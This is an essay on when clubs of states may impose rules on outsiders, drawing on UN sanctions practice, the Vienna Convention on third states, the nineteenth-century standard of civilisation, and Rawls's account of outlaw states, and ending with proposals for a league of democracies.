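# International rules that bind states shut out of writing them

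## How rules written by some states come to bind others

Some international rules come from a limited group of states, which then expects other states to obey them and often to enforce them on their own territory. On 6 August 1990, the United Nations Security Council imposed an embargo on Iraq and on Kuwait, which Iraq had just invaded. Switzerland did not belong to the United Nations and had no vote there, but its government decided the next day to apply the sanctions, according to Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international news service. Swiss officials then had to police Swiss firms under a rule that other governments had written. No treaty obliged them to, but the country's government, the Swiss Federal Council (1993), later wrote in a white paper that opposing a united Security Council alone could have "extremely serious consequences", and that the Security Council might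 use economic or even military pressure to make Switzerland comply.

In finance, weapons control, trade and environmental protection, some states write rules that others are expected to follow. More such rules have been proposed for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The group that writes the rules is often a club, meaning that it sets its own conditions of entry, makes rules among its members and gives them benefits that it denies to others. An outsider is a state that had no part in writing a rule but is expected to follow or enforce it. Lawyers and philosophers have both asked when a club may make demands on outsiders. Lawyers first ask whether the outsider consented, but many philosophers doubt that consent settles the matter.

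### Three roles and three kinds of outsider

In an ordinary treaty, the same states write the rules, are bound by them and enforce them. The 1990 embargo on Iraq divided these roles. The members of the Security Council wrote it, Iraq was its target, and governments everywhere had to enforce it. The Swiss white paper pointed out that such sanctions fall on UN members, which accepted the sanctions system when they joined. Iraq had therefore consented to the system, but Switzerland, one of the enforcers, had not.

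The roles also carry different burdens. A state subject to a rule loses some freedom of action. A state that enforces one pays for inspectors and customs checks, gives up trade, and may strain its relations with a neighbour over a decision it would not have made itself. A state that complains it had no say may therefore be objecting to being bound by the rule or to having to enforce it. A government that does not want nuclear weapons loses little from a ban on building them, but it can still object to running an expensive export-control office on other states' orders.

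A state may be outside an international organization because it was not invited, was refused admission or chose not to join. All three were possible under the founding treaty of the UN's predecessor, UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations* (1919). Under Article 1, an annex named the states that could be original members. Any other state could apply, but it needed the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly and had to give "effective guarantees of its sincere intention" to observe its obligations, so the members could reject a state they judged unfit. The United States could have joined as an original member but declined.

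An unwilling state has a weaker complaint about lacking a vote, because it could have had one. An uninvited state never had that choice. A state judged unfit can also ask what entitled its judges to assess it. The distinction between unwilling and excluded states is less clear when the conditions of entry are demanding. The League of Nations Covenant, for example, required new members to accept whatever regulations the League prescribed for their armed forces, and a government that stayed out over that clause could fairly say that the terms had excluded it.

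### The treaty rule on third states

International law starts from state consent, the principle that a state is bound only by obligations it has accepted. Articles 34 to 38 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply this principle to third states, meaning states that are not parties to a given treaty (text from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO 1980). Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent.

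A third state must consent more explicitly to an obligation than to a right. Under Article 35, an obligation arises only if the parties intended to create one and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. Article 36 presumes assent to a right unless the third state indicates otherwise, though a state that uses the right must meet the conditions attached to it. Article 37 gives third states a protection that outsiders rarely get elsewhere. Once a third state has accepted an obligation, the parties cannot change it without that state's agreement, unless they had all agreed otherwise.

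The principle is much older than the Convention. In 1923 Finland was in dispute with Soviet Russia over Eastern Carelia, a Russian province on the Finnish border. According to *Searching for the Eastern Carelia Principle*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, the League's Council could not start its dispute procedures without Russia's consent, so it requested an advisory opinion instead. It asked the Permanent Court of International Justice (1923) whether a 1920 peace treaty and a Russian declaration on the province's autonomy placed Russia under an obligation to Finland. Russia refused to take part, and the Court declined to answer. Its main ground, according to a case summary from IHRDA, an African human rights institute, was that no state has to submit its disputes to mediation, arbitration or any other peaceful settlement without its consent. The judges added that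 they could not establish the facts without Russia.

A state can consent in this legal sense and still have little choice. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter, but it does not mention economic pressure. As far as Article 52 goes, a government has consented even if it signed because its exporters would otherwise lose their largest market.

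### Exceptions to the rule

The Convention itself preserves an exception for custom. Under Article 38, a rule that began in a treaty can come to bind third states, without their signing anything, if it becomes customary law. Customary law forms when states generally follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it. A state that objected persistently while the rule was forming can claim an exemption, though lawyers disagree about how much weight that claim carries. Custom is not much help to a group of states that wants rules quickly. The legal scholar Krisch (2014) notes in *The Decay of Consent* that lawyers typically regard its traditional form as too slow and unpredictable for regulation.

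Security Council decisions reach much further, since UN members agree under Article 25 of the Charter to carry them out. Sanctions need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, with none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voting against. The Council first imposed mandatory sanctions in 1966, on the white minority regime in Southern Rhodesia, according to United Nations University's *Cases of Practice*. Members then turn such decisions into domestic law. Australia's *Charter of the United Nations Act 1945*, for instance, allows the Governor-General to make regulations to carry out the Council's non-military measures.

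Every member accepted Article 25 on joining, so strictly it does not override consent. But members accepted an open-ended duty to carry out decisions that they could not foresee and usually would not vote on. With Resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council extended that duty from sanctions on particular countries to general legislation by ordering all states to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state actors. Switzerland has had this duty since it joined the UN in 2002, and its foreign ministry (FDFA) says in *Sanctions* (2026) that the country is obliged to implement UN sanctions.

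Article 2(6) of the United Nations Charter directs the organisation to ensure that non-members act in accordance with the Charter's principles, so far as international peace and security require. Whether it places any duty on the non-members themselves is much less clear. The question came up over Namibia, which South Africa had governed under a League of Nations mandate and kept after the UN ended the mandate. In its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971), the International Court of Justice held by eleven votes to four that UN members were "under obligation" to recognise the illegality of South Africa's presence and to do nothing that supported it. The Court used softer words for non-members, saying that Articles 24 and 25 of the Charter did not bind them but that it was "incumbent upon" them to assist the UN's action. It was firm, however, that a non-member that dealt with South Africa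 over Namibia could not expect the UN or its members to recognise the results.

Under Article 17 of the League of Nations Covenant, a non-member in a dispute was to be invited to accept the obligations of membership for that dispute alone, on conditions the Council thought just. If it refused and went to war against a member, the sanctions of Article 16 applied to it as they would to a member that went to war in breach of the Covenant. Members had to cut off all trade and finance with that state. They also had to prevent dealings between its nationals and those of any other state, "whether a Member of the League or not", so the burden could fall on third countries outside the dispute. Article 17 did not legally bind the non-member, however. It set out what members would do to that state, and the Eastern Carelia opinion confirmed that a non-member could still refuse the League's procedures.

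Article 75 of the Vienna Convention comes closest to letting others impose a treaty on a state against its will. The Convention's rules, including the one on third states, are "without prejudice" to any treaty obligation that arises for an aggressor state from measures taken in conformity with the UN Charter. A peace settlement could therefore bind an aggressor that never agreed to it. The article leaves this possibility open but does not say how such an obligation would arise. Much also depends on who identifies the aggressor. Under the Charter, the Security Council does so, and any permanent member can veto the finding.

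### Pressure without legal obligation

A club can often do without any of these exceptions. Krisch examined whether international law was moving away from consent in three fields: antitrust, climate change and terrorism financing. He found that the law still rested largely on consent, but that governments increasingly bypassed it through informal and unilateral arrangements that depend less on consent and are often strongly hierarchical. Three fields are a small sample, and he chose ones where the need for common action is strong, which are also the kind where clubs tend to form.

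The simplest route is a condition on market access. A large economy admits goods or firms only if they meet its rules, and foreign producers comply to keep selling there. Although the importing state formally regulates only its own market, the exporter's government may have to help enforce those rules by inspecting factories and issuing certificates.

Blacklisting works through third parties. A club of governments names a state as non-compliant, and governments, banks and firms then restrict their dealings with that state, sometimes well beyond what the club asked for. The best-known list belongs to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

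If a few states make nearly all of something that others need, such as specialised nuclear equipment, they have similar power over buyers. They can agree to sell it only on certain conditions, which can include limits on resale that the buying state has to enforce on its own companies.

The last route is adherence, in which a state unilaterally promises to follow a club's rules without membership or a vote. Switzerland did this with UN sanctions before 2002. In a note that the United Nations (1992) circulated, Switzerland reported its measures against Yugoslavia "as a country which is not a member". It also follows European Union sanctions without belonging to the EU, according to Global Sanctions, a reference site on sanctions law. Under the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 22 March 2002 on the Implementation of International Sanctions* (2002), the government may enforce sanctions from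 the UN, from the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe, or from the country's "most significant trading partners". When the Federal Council wrote its white paper, more than 70% of Swiss imports came from the EU and more than 58% of exports went there. Switzerland can decline to follow a given measure, but it has no equivalent of Article 37, and the EU can change its sanctions without asking Switzerland.

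| Route | Who writes | Who obeys | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | States generally, through practice | All states, except perhaps persistent objectors | Any affected state |
| Security Council decision | The Council's fifteen members | The target and all UN members | All UN members |
| Market access | The importing state or club | Foreign producers | The importer, often with help from the exporter's government |
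| Blacklisting | The club | The listed state | Governments, banks and firms, inside the club and out |
| Scarce input | The suppliers | The buyers | The suppliers, and buyers who must control resale |
| Adherence | The club | The adhering state | The adhering state, at home |

### Two senses of legitimacy

A club may be able to make outsiders comply without having the right to do so. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two senses of "legitimacy". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes the right to issue rules and to penalize disobedience or reward compliance. Sociological legitimacy, or perceived legitimacy, is the widespread belief, whether among governments or ordinary citizens, that the institution has that right.

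Normative legitimacy gives those subject to a rule what Buchanan and Keohane call content-independent reasons to comply, which hold whatever one thinks of the particular rule. Their example is a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules. An outsider has made no such agreement, so any such reasons it has must come from somewhere else. They may also require less than obedience. Buchanan and Keohane also count reasons not to interfere with other people's compliance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes a view on which an authority may be permitted to issue commands that nobody has a duty to obey. This leaves room for a middle position, in which an outsider need not join an embargo but should not help smugglers evade it.

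An institution can have one kind of legitimacy without the other because a belief about a right can be mistaken. The governments that wrote the League Covenant described their rule over colonised peoples as a "sacred trust of civilisation", but believing this did not give them a right to rule. Conversely, Buchanan and Keohane warn that people who hold global institutions to unrealistic standards may withdraw support from ones that deserve it. That does practical damage because an institution's work may depend on whether those it addresses regard its rules as binding.

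Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as a test of normative legitimacy. They argue that a government that systematically abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on by consenting, and that requiring every state to agree would give tyrannies a veto. Consent from a weak democracy is also doubtful evidence. Staying out of the World Trade Organization would harm such a state so much that its participation is "hardly voluntary". The best defence of the consent test is that it protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that weak states hold the majority in multilateral institutions and have more to fear from powerful states acting outside them. That is a fair answer for the UN General Assembly or the WTO, but it is much less persuasive for a club in which the weak states have no seat.

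Compliance alone is poor evidence of either kind of legitimacy. The Swiss white paper gave several reasons for joining UN sanctions: a small country's interest in a working system of collective security, solidarity with other states, and fear of what would follow a refusal. It also reserved the right to stay out if major states abstained. Someone watching Swiss customs officers turn back a shipment for Iraq could not have told which of those reasons had led Switzerland to comply.

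## States judged unfit to take part: the standard of civilisation and Rawls's outlaw states

Switzerland chose to stay outside the United Nations, but in the nineteenth century European governments and the United States denied many states legal equality because they judged them unfit for it. The excluded states still had to follow rules that those governments had written, often on their own territory. Philosophers have since asked when a state can deserve such treatment, and the American philosopher John Rawls gives the fullest answer in his account of "outlaw states".

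### The standard of civilisation

European lawyers separated insiders from outsiders first by Christianity and later by "civilisation", according to *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2008), a Pashukanis blog review of the legal scholar Gerry Simpson's book of the same name. To count as civilised, a state mainly had to give foreigners the rights they had in Europe, such as secure property, freedom to trade and a fair trial. European governments also looked for an effective administration, written laws, permanent diplomats and respect for the laws of war. No treaty set out this test, which the review calls "usefully elusive". In 1883 the Scottish jurist James Lorimer divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage groups. He gave only partial recognition to the barbarous group, in which he put China, Japan, Persia and the Ottoman Empire.

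Partial recognition usually came with an unequal treaty. The best-known clause set up consular courts, where a foreigner accused of a crime was tried by his own country's consul under that country's law. Lawyers call this extraterritoriality. *Territorial Foundations of the Sovereign State in East Asia* points out that treaties between two governments were ordinary practice at the time, but these created spaces of exception for foreigners on Asian land. To end these treaties, a state had to prove the quality of its courts to the governments whose merchants enjoyed the exemption.

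Japan is the clearest case of an excluded state that later gained admission. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American gunships in 1853 and obtained a first treaty without firing them. The American consul Townsend Harris followed in 1856 and negotiated a commercial treaty. Mohammad Shahabuddin's *The 'Standard of Civilization' in International Law* (2019) describes its one-sided terms. Americans in Japan answered to American consuls. Japan had to extend to the United States any privilege it later gave another country, and got no such promise in return. It also lost full control of its tariffs. Harris kept citing the law of nations to support his demands, but the Japanese negotiators hardly knew what it was. Their government signed, and no rule of that period voided a treaty because one side had brought warships.

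Japan then rewrote its criminal law, built courts on European models and adopted a constitution. In July 1894, some days before Japan's war with China began, Britain agreed to give up its consular courts from 1899. Most other powers came to terms during or after the war, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, says that the Western powers agreed to renegotiate only after Japan had defeated China, which doesn't quite fit the date of the British agreement. Legal reform and military success probably both counted, and they are hard to separate, since a modern army was itself evidence of an effective state. The Japanese writer Okakura Kakuzo credited military success, writing in 1906, just after Japan's war with Russia, that the West called Japan "civilized since she began to commit wholesale slaughter on Manchurian battlefields".

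Japan had suffered under the standard but also applied it to its neighbours. As early as 1876 it forced a treaty on Korea that gave Japanese residents there their own consular jurisdiction. Shahabuddin argues that Japanese scholars adopted the European standard instrumentally and made it a language of empire. Such rankings had long been familiar to them. Chinese histories had classed the Japanese among the eastern barbarians, and Japan had claimed similar superiority over Korea. Japan's admission therefore gave the standard another enforcer and did not weaken it. Admission also did not always bring equality. The European powers let the Ottoman Empire into their concert in 1856 but kept their consular privileges there for decades. China did not get rid of consular courts until 1943.

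### Simpson's three languages

Simpson (2004) treats the standard of civilisation as one part of a longer history. He describes international law since the Congress of Vienna in 1815 as an interplay of the languages of great-power prerogative, outlawry and sovereign equality. Lawyers and diplomats have used all three at once, often in the same institution.

In *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, Simpson (2012) restates his definition of legalised hegemony: minor powers recognise the superior status of a powerful elite as a political fact, and constitutional privileges, rights and duties follow from that recognition. States within the elite treat each other as rough equals. The veto in the UN Security Council is the obvious modern example of legalised hegemony. Outlawry, which Simpson also calls anti-pluralism, means giving some states a lesser legal standing because of how they govern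 or behave.

*Great Powers and Outlaw States* divides sovereign equality into three parts, according to a review of the book. Formal equality means that states are equal before a court. Legislative equality combines state consent with the principle that all states have equal weight in making norms. Existential equality means that each state may choose its own political, social and economic system. Great-power privilege mainly reduces legislative equality, while treating states as outlaws mainly reduces existential equality. Japan lost some of both under the unequal treaties, since it had no part in making the rules and had to rebuild its legal system to escape the treaties.

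The balance between the three languages has shifted several times. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1907, small states with equal votes blocked a permanent arbitration court because they would not accept any ranking of states not based on population. In 1945 the founders of the United Nations gave five powers a veto but largely stopped testing how members governed themselves. Traces of the old test survive in Article 4 of the UN Charter, which opens membership to "peace-loving" states, and in the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which still mentions "civilized nations". In Simpson's reading, the Nuremberg trials helped the universal approach by punishing individual Nazi leaders, which drew attention away from the criminal conduct of Germany as a state.

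Simpson dates the return of outlawry to the 1990s, and his main example is Iraq. The embargo that Swiss customs officers helped to enforce grew into a long sanctions regime that he calls quasi-penal. Traditional outlaws lived beyond the reach of society, but this modern form of outlawry subjects a state to more rules, all written by others. Simpson writes that the modern outlaw state is more likely to face "constant monitoring and occasionally arbitrary violence".

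The review doubts that the great powers act together as much as Simpson's theory requires, since by his own timeline they did not do so during the Cold War. In *The End of the End of History* (2016), Simpson also corrected his earlier contrast between a UN Charter that defers to states on their internal affairs and a newer liberalism that overrides them. He now thought that the Charter contains many ways of overriding states, and that liberal advocates of intervention were inconsistent, "seeking it there, resisting it here". Simpson's history shows that legal equality and exclusion have coexisted for two centuries, but it does not address when excluding a state is justified. Rawls is the natural source to turn to on that question.

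### Rawls's five kinds of society

Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, argues that a just liberal democracy's foreign policy should depend on the kind of society it is dealing with. Liberal peoples are constitutional democracies. Decent peoples are not democratic, but they are peaceful, protect basic human rights and consult all groups before making decisions. Their judges also sincerely believe that the law serves a common good. His example is an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims hold the highest offices but other religions flourish and officials must answer objections on their merits. Rawls calls liberal and decent peoples together "well-ordered".

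Three kinds of society are not well-ordered. Outlaw states refuse to comply with a reasonable law of peoples. Typically they think that advancing their own interests is reason enough for war. Rawls also includes governments that attack nobody but violate the human rights of minorities at home. A liberal democracy that fights for wealth or power becomes an outlaw state too. Burdened societies are not aggressive, but they lack the political traditions, the skills and often the resources to become well-ordered. Benevolent absolutisms respect most human rights but give their people no meaningful part in political decisions.

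| Kind of society | Represented in the agreement | How well-ordered peoples should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal peoples | Yes | As equals |
| Decent peoples | Yes, separately | As equals, with no sanctions to make them liberal |
| Outlaw states | No | Criticism, pressure and exclusion, with force in self-defence or grave cases |
| Burdened societies | No | Assistance until they can manage their own affairs |
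| Benevolent absolutisms | No | They keep the right to defend themselves |

### Who takes part in the agreement

Rawls finds the rules by a thought experiment that he calls the original position. Imagined representatives choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides the facts that would let them favour their own side. He had used it in 1971 to work out justice within one liberal society, and here he uses it twice more. In the first international position, the parties represent liberal peoples. They do not know the size, population, strength or natural resources of the people they speak for, but they do know that its conditions are good enough for constitutional democracy. In the second, representatives of decent peoples go through the same exercise on their own. Both groups settle on eight principles:

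1. Peoples respect each other's freedom and independence.
2. They keep their treaties and other undertakings.
3. They are equals, and take part in the agreements that bind them.
4. They do not intervene in each other's affairs.
5. They may fight in self-defence but may not start a war for other reasons.
6. They honour human rights.
7. They observe limits on how they conduct a war.
8. They help peoples whose circumstances stand in the way of a just or decent government.

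The third principle provides for a share in making agreements, which the three remaining kinds of society did not have here. This is partly because Rawls begins with ideal theory, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains, assumes that everyone is generally willing to comply and that conditions are reasonably favourable. He asks only afterwards what to do about outlaw societies, which will not comply, and burdened societies, which cannot.

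Benevolent absolutisms fit neither description. They keep the peace and largely respect human rights, and Rawls says little about them beyond granting them a right to self-defence. The most likely reason for leaving them out is that a ruler who never consults his people cannot claim to know what terms they would accept. This is a reason to doubt that the ruler can speak for his people, but it gives the people no reason to accept terms agreed without them.

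The absence of burdened societies matters more, because the eighth principle is a duty to assist them. Only the prospective donors agree to it. The veil of ignorance hides much from them, but they know that their own conditions are favourable, so they have no reason to worry that they would suffer if they set the level of aid too low. Rawls ends the duty once a society can run its own affairs reasonably, even if it is still poor. The historian Perry Anderson observes in *Arms and Rights* that this makes each society essentially responsible for its own economic fate.

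A defender of Rawls can answer that the original position is a way of testing reasons and that no real government sits in it, so a burdened society loses nothing by being absent if it could endorse the principles. Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, disputes that Rawls's principles meet this condition. He accepts the original position but argues that the parties would choose quite different principles if they took account of the "global basic structure", the worldwide institutions that shape how people's lives go. These would include principles of distributive justice between societies, which Rawls does not supply. Buchanan concludes that Rawls wrote rules for a "vanished Westphalian world" of largely self-contained states.

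*Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* defends Rawls against a similar demand for more expansive principles by arguing that they would needlessly duplicate entitlements. That argument works better for citizens of well-ordered states than for members of burdened societies, who may have few entitlements to duplicate. Buchanan's position is stronger here, because a representative who might turn out to speak for a poor and badly governed country would surely have asked about trade and debt.

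### How human rights bind a state with no representative

Rawls's short list of human rights includes subsistence and security, freedom from slavery and serfdom, some liberty of conscience, personal property and the equal treatment of similar cases. It does not include a right to vote. He says these rights bind every society, including outlaw states, whether or not anyone there supports them.

Rawls argues that a society that regularly violates these rights has no real system of cooperation, only commands backed by force. Liberal and decent peoples both accept the rights, though for different reasons, so he thinks nobody can dismiss them as peculiarly Western. He does not base them on any theory of human nature or of God, because many decent peoples might reject such a theory. He concludes that refusing to tolerate outlaw states follows from liberalism and decency, and adds that everyone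 is safer if such states change.

If this argument works, it shows that well-ordered peoples may act against an outlaw state, but that permission does not by itself give the outlaw state a duty. To establish the duty, Rawls needs a further principle, reciprocity, under which the law of peoples requires of others only what they could reasonably accept once they were ready to treat everyone else as equals. In effect, he replaces a state's consent with what it would accept if it were reasonable.

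This seems right for a ban on slavery or massacre, and hardly anyone would insist on the government's signature first. Rawls's reasoning is a much weaker basis for detailed rules on export licences or bank supervision, because reasonable governments disagree about those. It supports a short list of duties that bind everyone, but a club that wants to impose a longer list will need another argument.

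In a draft paper on liberal foreign policy, the philosopher Michael Blake argues that liberal states may sometimes act on principles that they know less liberal states could not accept. He would keep to a short list of human rights in the international law that constrains military action, and let a longer list guide each liberal state's foreign policy. He is candid in not pretending that less liberal states would agree, but he also gives up the claim that they have any duty to follow the longer list.

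### The argument from forfeited standing

Rawls's book contains the parts of the best case for excluding outlaw states from writing rules, though he never sets it out in one place. A government that demands a vote is asking others to treat it as an equal. Equals owe each other reciprocity, so each must offer terms it sincerely believes the others could accept, and keep to them even when it could gain by cheating. A government that attacks its neighbours whenever it expects to gain offers no such terms, and would probably use a vote for the same end. It therefore has little ground to complain if others don't treat it as an equal.

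Rawls thinks such a government cannot defend itself by calling equality a Western idea either. He asks in what other relation a people and its regime could "reasonably expect to stand".

The argument is strong where the state has rejected the thing under discussion. Few people would want a government fighting a war of conquest to help draft the rules on conquest. But the argument does not obviously extend to other subjects. Simpson cites the legal scholar José Alvarez's remark that many governments with bad human rights records comply with their trade and economic agreements. These governments have not rejected reciprocity in trade, and it is not clear why they should lose their say over customs rules because of how they treat prisoners.

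The forfeiture argument also cannot explain why burdened societies and benevolent absolutisms have no say. They have not rejected reciprocity, so they have nothing to forfeit. Anyone who wants to leave them out has to argue that they lack the capacity to take part, the same argument Lorimer and the consular powers made about Japan.

### Judges with a stake in the verdict

In Rawls's account, well-ordered peoples decide among themselves which states are outlaws, and he describes no court to do it. He wants these peoples to form a "confederative center", either inside the United Nations or in separate alliances, where they can settle a common opinion and policy toward all other states. Such an alliance could easily become an exclusive club. It may cut off aid to outlaw states and refuse them membership of beneficial arrangements, and Rawls calls the decision about how hard to press them "essentially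 a matter of political judgment". The governments that assessed Japan's courts were just as free to use their own judgment, and their traders gained from every year of delay.

Rawls's main safeguard is that decent peoples, who are not liberal, would endorse the same principles. Their endorsement is rather weak support, because a people counts as decent only if it is already peaceful and honours human rights. Anyone who disputed the fifth or sixth principle would therefore be excluded from the second original position. Decent peoples also have no say in what counts as decent. Rawls proposes the criteria himself, and conjectures that most reasonable citizens of a liberal society would find peoples who meet them acceptable.

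Other critics disagree about where Rawls should have drawn the line. The philosopher Catherine Audard describes opposite complaints: some critics say he tolerates too many limits on human rights, while cultural relativists such as John Gray and Barry Hindess say he treats a liberal model as universal. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2001), in *Rawls on International Justice*, asks why Rawls accommodates decent non-liberal societies abroad but not non-liberals at home. Rawls answers a related worry by arguing that groups can deserve equal treatment even if they do not treat their own members equally. For example, public authorities may consult a hierarchical church and a congregational one on the same footing. Stricter criteria would satisfy the critics who find Rawls too tolerant, but would also make more states outsiders.

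A Rawlsian can fairly say that every argument has to start from some premise, and that a rule against slavery is no worse because interested parties proposed it. Rawls says that the objectivity of the law of peoples depends on its content, not its place of origin. This is a good defence of the rule, but it helps much less in deciding whether a particular government has broken it. That is a question of fact, and a judge with a stake in the answer is poorly placed to settle it.

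### Whom the label reaches

Rawls's definition covers powerful democracies as well as dictatorships. He grants that "so-called liberal societies" sometimes fight for gain, but says this only shows that they may act wrongly. He has no procedure for declaring one of them an outlaw, and it is hard to imagine its allies doing so. The *Great Powers and Outlaw States* review notes that critics regularly accuse Russia and China of the conduct that makes a state an outlaw, and both hold vetoes in the Security Council. In practice, other states seem to treat a state as an outlaw only when it both behaves badly and has limited power.

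Uneven enforcement is a stronger objection to excluding states from rule-making than to blaming them for what they did. The usual reply is that it does not excuse the guilty, just as a burglar cannot escape conviction by pointing to another who got away. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait was no less wrong because stronger states have also invaded their neighbours. But if only weak offenders lose their seats, the strong offenders who remain can write rules that suit them, so the harm extends beyond the unfair treatment of the excluded state.

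The label would be less arbitrary if it depended on something outsiders could check. Simpson discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Isobel Roele to single out states for being incorrigible instead of illiberal. He thinks this fits what happened with Serbia, Iraq and Libya, when governments lost patience after these states had ignored repeated Security Council resolutions. Defiance of a resolution is at least a matter of record, but the test is only as even-handed as the Council, where permanent members can veto resolutions against themselves.

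### Governments and the people behind them

Excluding a government also excludes its population, who may have had no part in what it did. Rawls holds an outlaw state's leaders and officials responsible for its wars, but excuses most soldiers and ordinary civilians, whom the state has often kept ignorant. If civilians are not responsible for the offence, it is hard to see how they can have forfeited anything by it.

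The difficulty comes from treating whole societies as single agents. Rawls treats a society like a person, with its own interests and with responsibility that carries over time. The political theorist Charles Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, sees this as the main theoretical difference from his own cosmopolitan view, which starts from individuals. Buchanan adds that the populations of actual states are not "peoples" in Rawls's sense, and that Rawls leaves out conflicts between groups inside a state. A persecuted minority in an outlaw state therefore has no government to speak for it and no place of its own in the agreement.

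The Rawlsian reply is fairly good here. Giving a dictator a seat would not have given that minority a voice either, and a dictator who voted on human rights rules would probably vote to weaken them. The short list of rights exists to benefit people like these. Buchanan and Keohane's objection to the consent of abusive governments also supports this reply.

The reply is weaker for better governments and broader rules. Under a benevolent absolutism, or a flawed government with some popular support, a seat may be the only way for the public's interests to be represented. The population will also suffer much of the harm from an embargo or a ban on technology. An international body can refuse a government its seat and still hear from its people. In 1974 the UN General Assembly stopped South Africa's apartheid government from taking part in its work, and in the same year it let African liberation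 movements attend as observers.

### Losing a vote and losing the law's protection

The South African case also shows the difference between two penalties that are often confused in arguments about outlaw states: losing a vote and losing the law's protection. About two weeks before the Assembly acted, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had vetoed South Africa's expulsion from the UN. South Africa therefore lost its voice in the Assembly but remained a member, with the Charter's duties and its protection against attack. A state that loses its vote has no say in the rules. If it loses the law's protection, others may do things to it that they may not do to any other state, which needs a much stronger justification. The likelihood that a government would misuse its vote is a reason to withhold the vote, but not to bomb the country's cities.

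Under Rawls's theory, outlaw states lose more than a say in the rules. In grave cases they also lose protection from intervention. By implication they lose the right to wage war in self-defence too, since he gives it only to societies that are not aggressive and honour human rights. Existing law protects outlaw states better on this point, because Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises the right of self-defence for any member that suffers an armed attack and makes no such exception.

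Rawls is far more protective of the people who live under such governments. Civilians and soldiers keep their human rights in wartime, and the victors must let a defeated society have a well-ordered government of its own. He condemns the American fire-bombing of Tokyo and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as grave wrongs. But he allows one exception, the supreme emergency, and thinks Britain's bombing of German cities was arguably justifiable while it stood alone against Nazi Germany. So civilians whom he considers blameless can still lose the law's protection because of what their government has done, and the state that wants to attack them decides whether the emergency is real.

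## The proposed league of democracies and the tests of legitimacy

Rawls wanted well-ordered peoples to agree on a common policy toward all other states, perhaps in an alliance of their own. In 2006 a group of American foreign policy scholars proposed such an alliance because the UN Security Council had failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda and for years had not acted effectively in the former Yugoslavia. Their proposal, and a more cautious one that followed, would let democracies send troops into another country when the Council would not act. The two proposals differ mainly in whether that country has agreed to such intervention beforehand, so they are useful for comparing theories about what a group of states may demand of outsiders.

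### The Concert of Democracies

The idea came from the Princeton Project on National Security, a study with more than 400 participants. *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law*, by the project's directors, Ikenberry and Slaughter (2006), proposed reforming the United Nations first. If that proved impossible, a Concert of Democracies would give liberal democracies another place to authorise collective action, including the use of force, by a supermajority vote. Opinio Juris' *Report from the Blue-Ribbon Princeton Project* (2006), a notice on an international law blog, called the recommendations "eminently sensible" but apparently found no reference to international law as such in the report.

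Another version, published by the Carnegie Council, would also have the league promote economic growth, among its members and worldwide. The Atlantic Council's *An Alliance of Democracies* (2021) was openly about rivalry with China and other autocracies. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has since proposed a coalition of democracies for AI.

In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane describe the most plausible form of a coalition that authorises force. Its members would be established liberal democracies with entrenched rights, independent courts and strong civil societies. They could start deliberating only after the Security Council had failed to act, and would have to warn the Council before going ahead. They could intervene only against massive violations of the most basic human rights, such as genocide. Before intervening, the states in favour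 would have to answer questions from states that had doubts. Afterwards, an independent body would have free access to the country and report on whether the case for intervening had been credible.

The argument for trusting democracies with this decision is that they are more committed to human rights and that a free press and political opposition expose bad reasons for war. Buchanan and Keohane accept this only in part. Elected leaders answer to their own voters, so they may discount the deaths of the foreigners they mean to rescue. They may also pursue strategic interests while claiming humanitarian motives, sometimes without admitting it to themselves.

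The Concert would leave out China, Russia and every other state that failed its test of democracy. A draft treaty in the Princeton report obliged members not to use force against each other, so they could have authorised invasions of other countries but not of one another. Either Buchanan or Keohane heard Chinese participants attack the idea at meetings in Shanghai and Beijing. Both feared that excluded powers would close their airspace, form new alliances and stop cooperating on trade and climate change. They concluded that somewhat better decisions about intervention were not worth that risk.

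### Intervention agreed in advance

Buchanan and Keohane prefer what they call a precommitment regime. An elected government would sign a contract authorising a group of democracies, the guarantors, to intervene on its territory if it faced violence it could not control or was removed by force. The guarantors could act if the Security Council did not, and the contract would specify which of them had to send troops.

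Each contract would list its own triggers for intervention. These would include massive human rights violations after the government had lost control and, if the parties wished, a military coup. An elected government that slowly turned authoritarian would not trigger intervention, because outsiders cannot reliably tell whether such a government is undermining democracy or doing what its voters wanted.

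A legitimate government could cancel the contract at will, but coup leaders could not. The contract would lapse if the protected government became repressive or threatened its neighbours. The Security Council could also void it by a procedural vote of nine of its fifteen members, which no permanent member can veto. China and Russia would therefore keep some control, though they could not stop the arrangement alone.

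Some lawyers hold that a state cannot consent to the use of force against itself. Buchanan and Keohane answer that a contract allowing such force is with the country's people, and the government signs it as their agent. Any force would then be used against whoever had taken power from the people.

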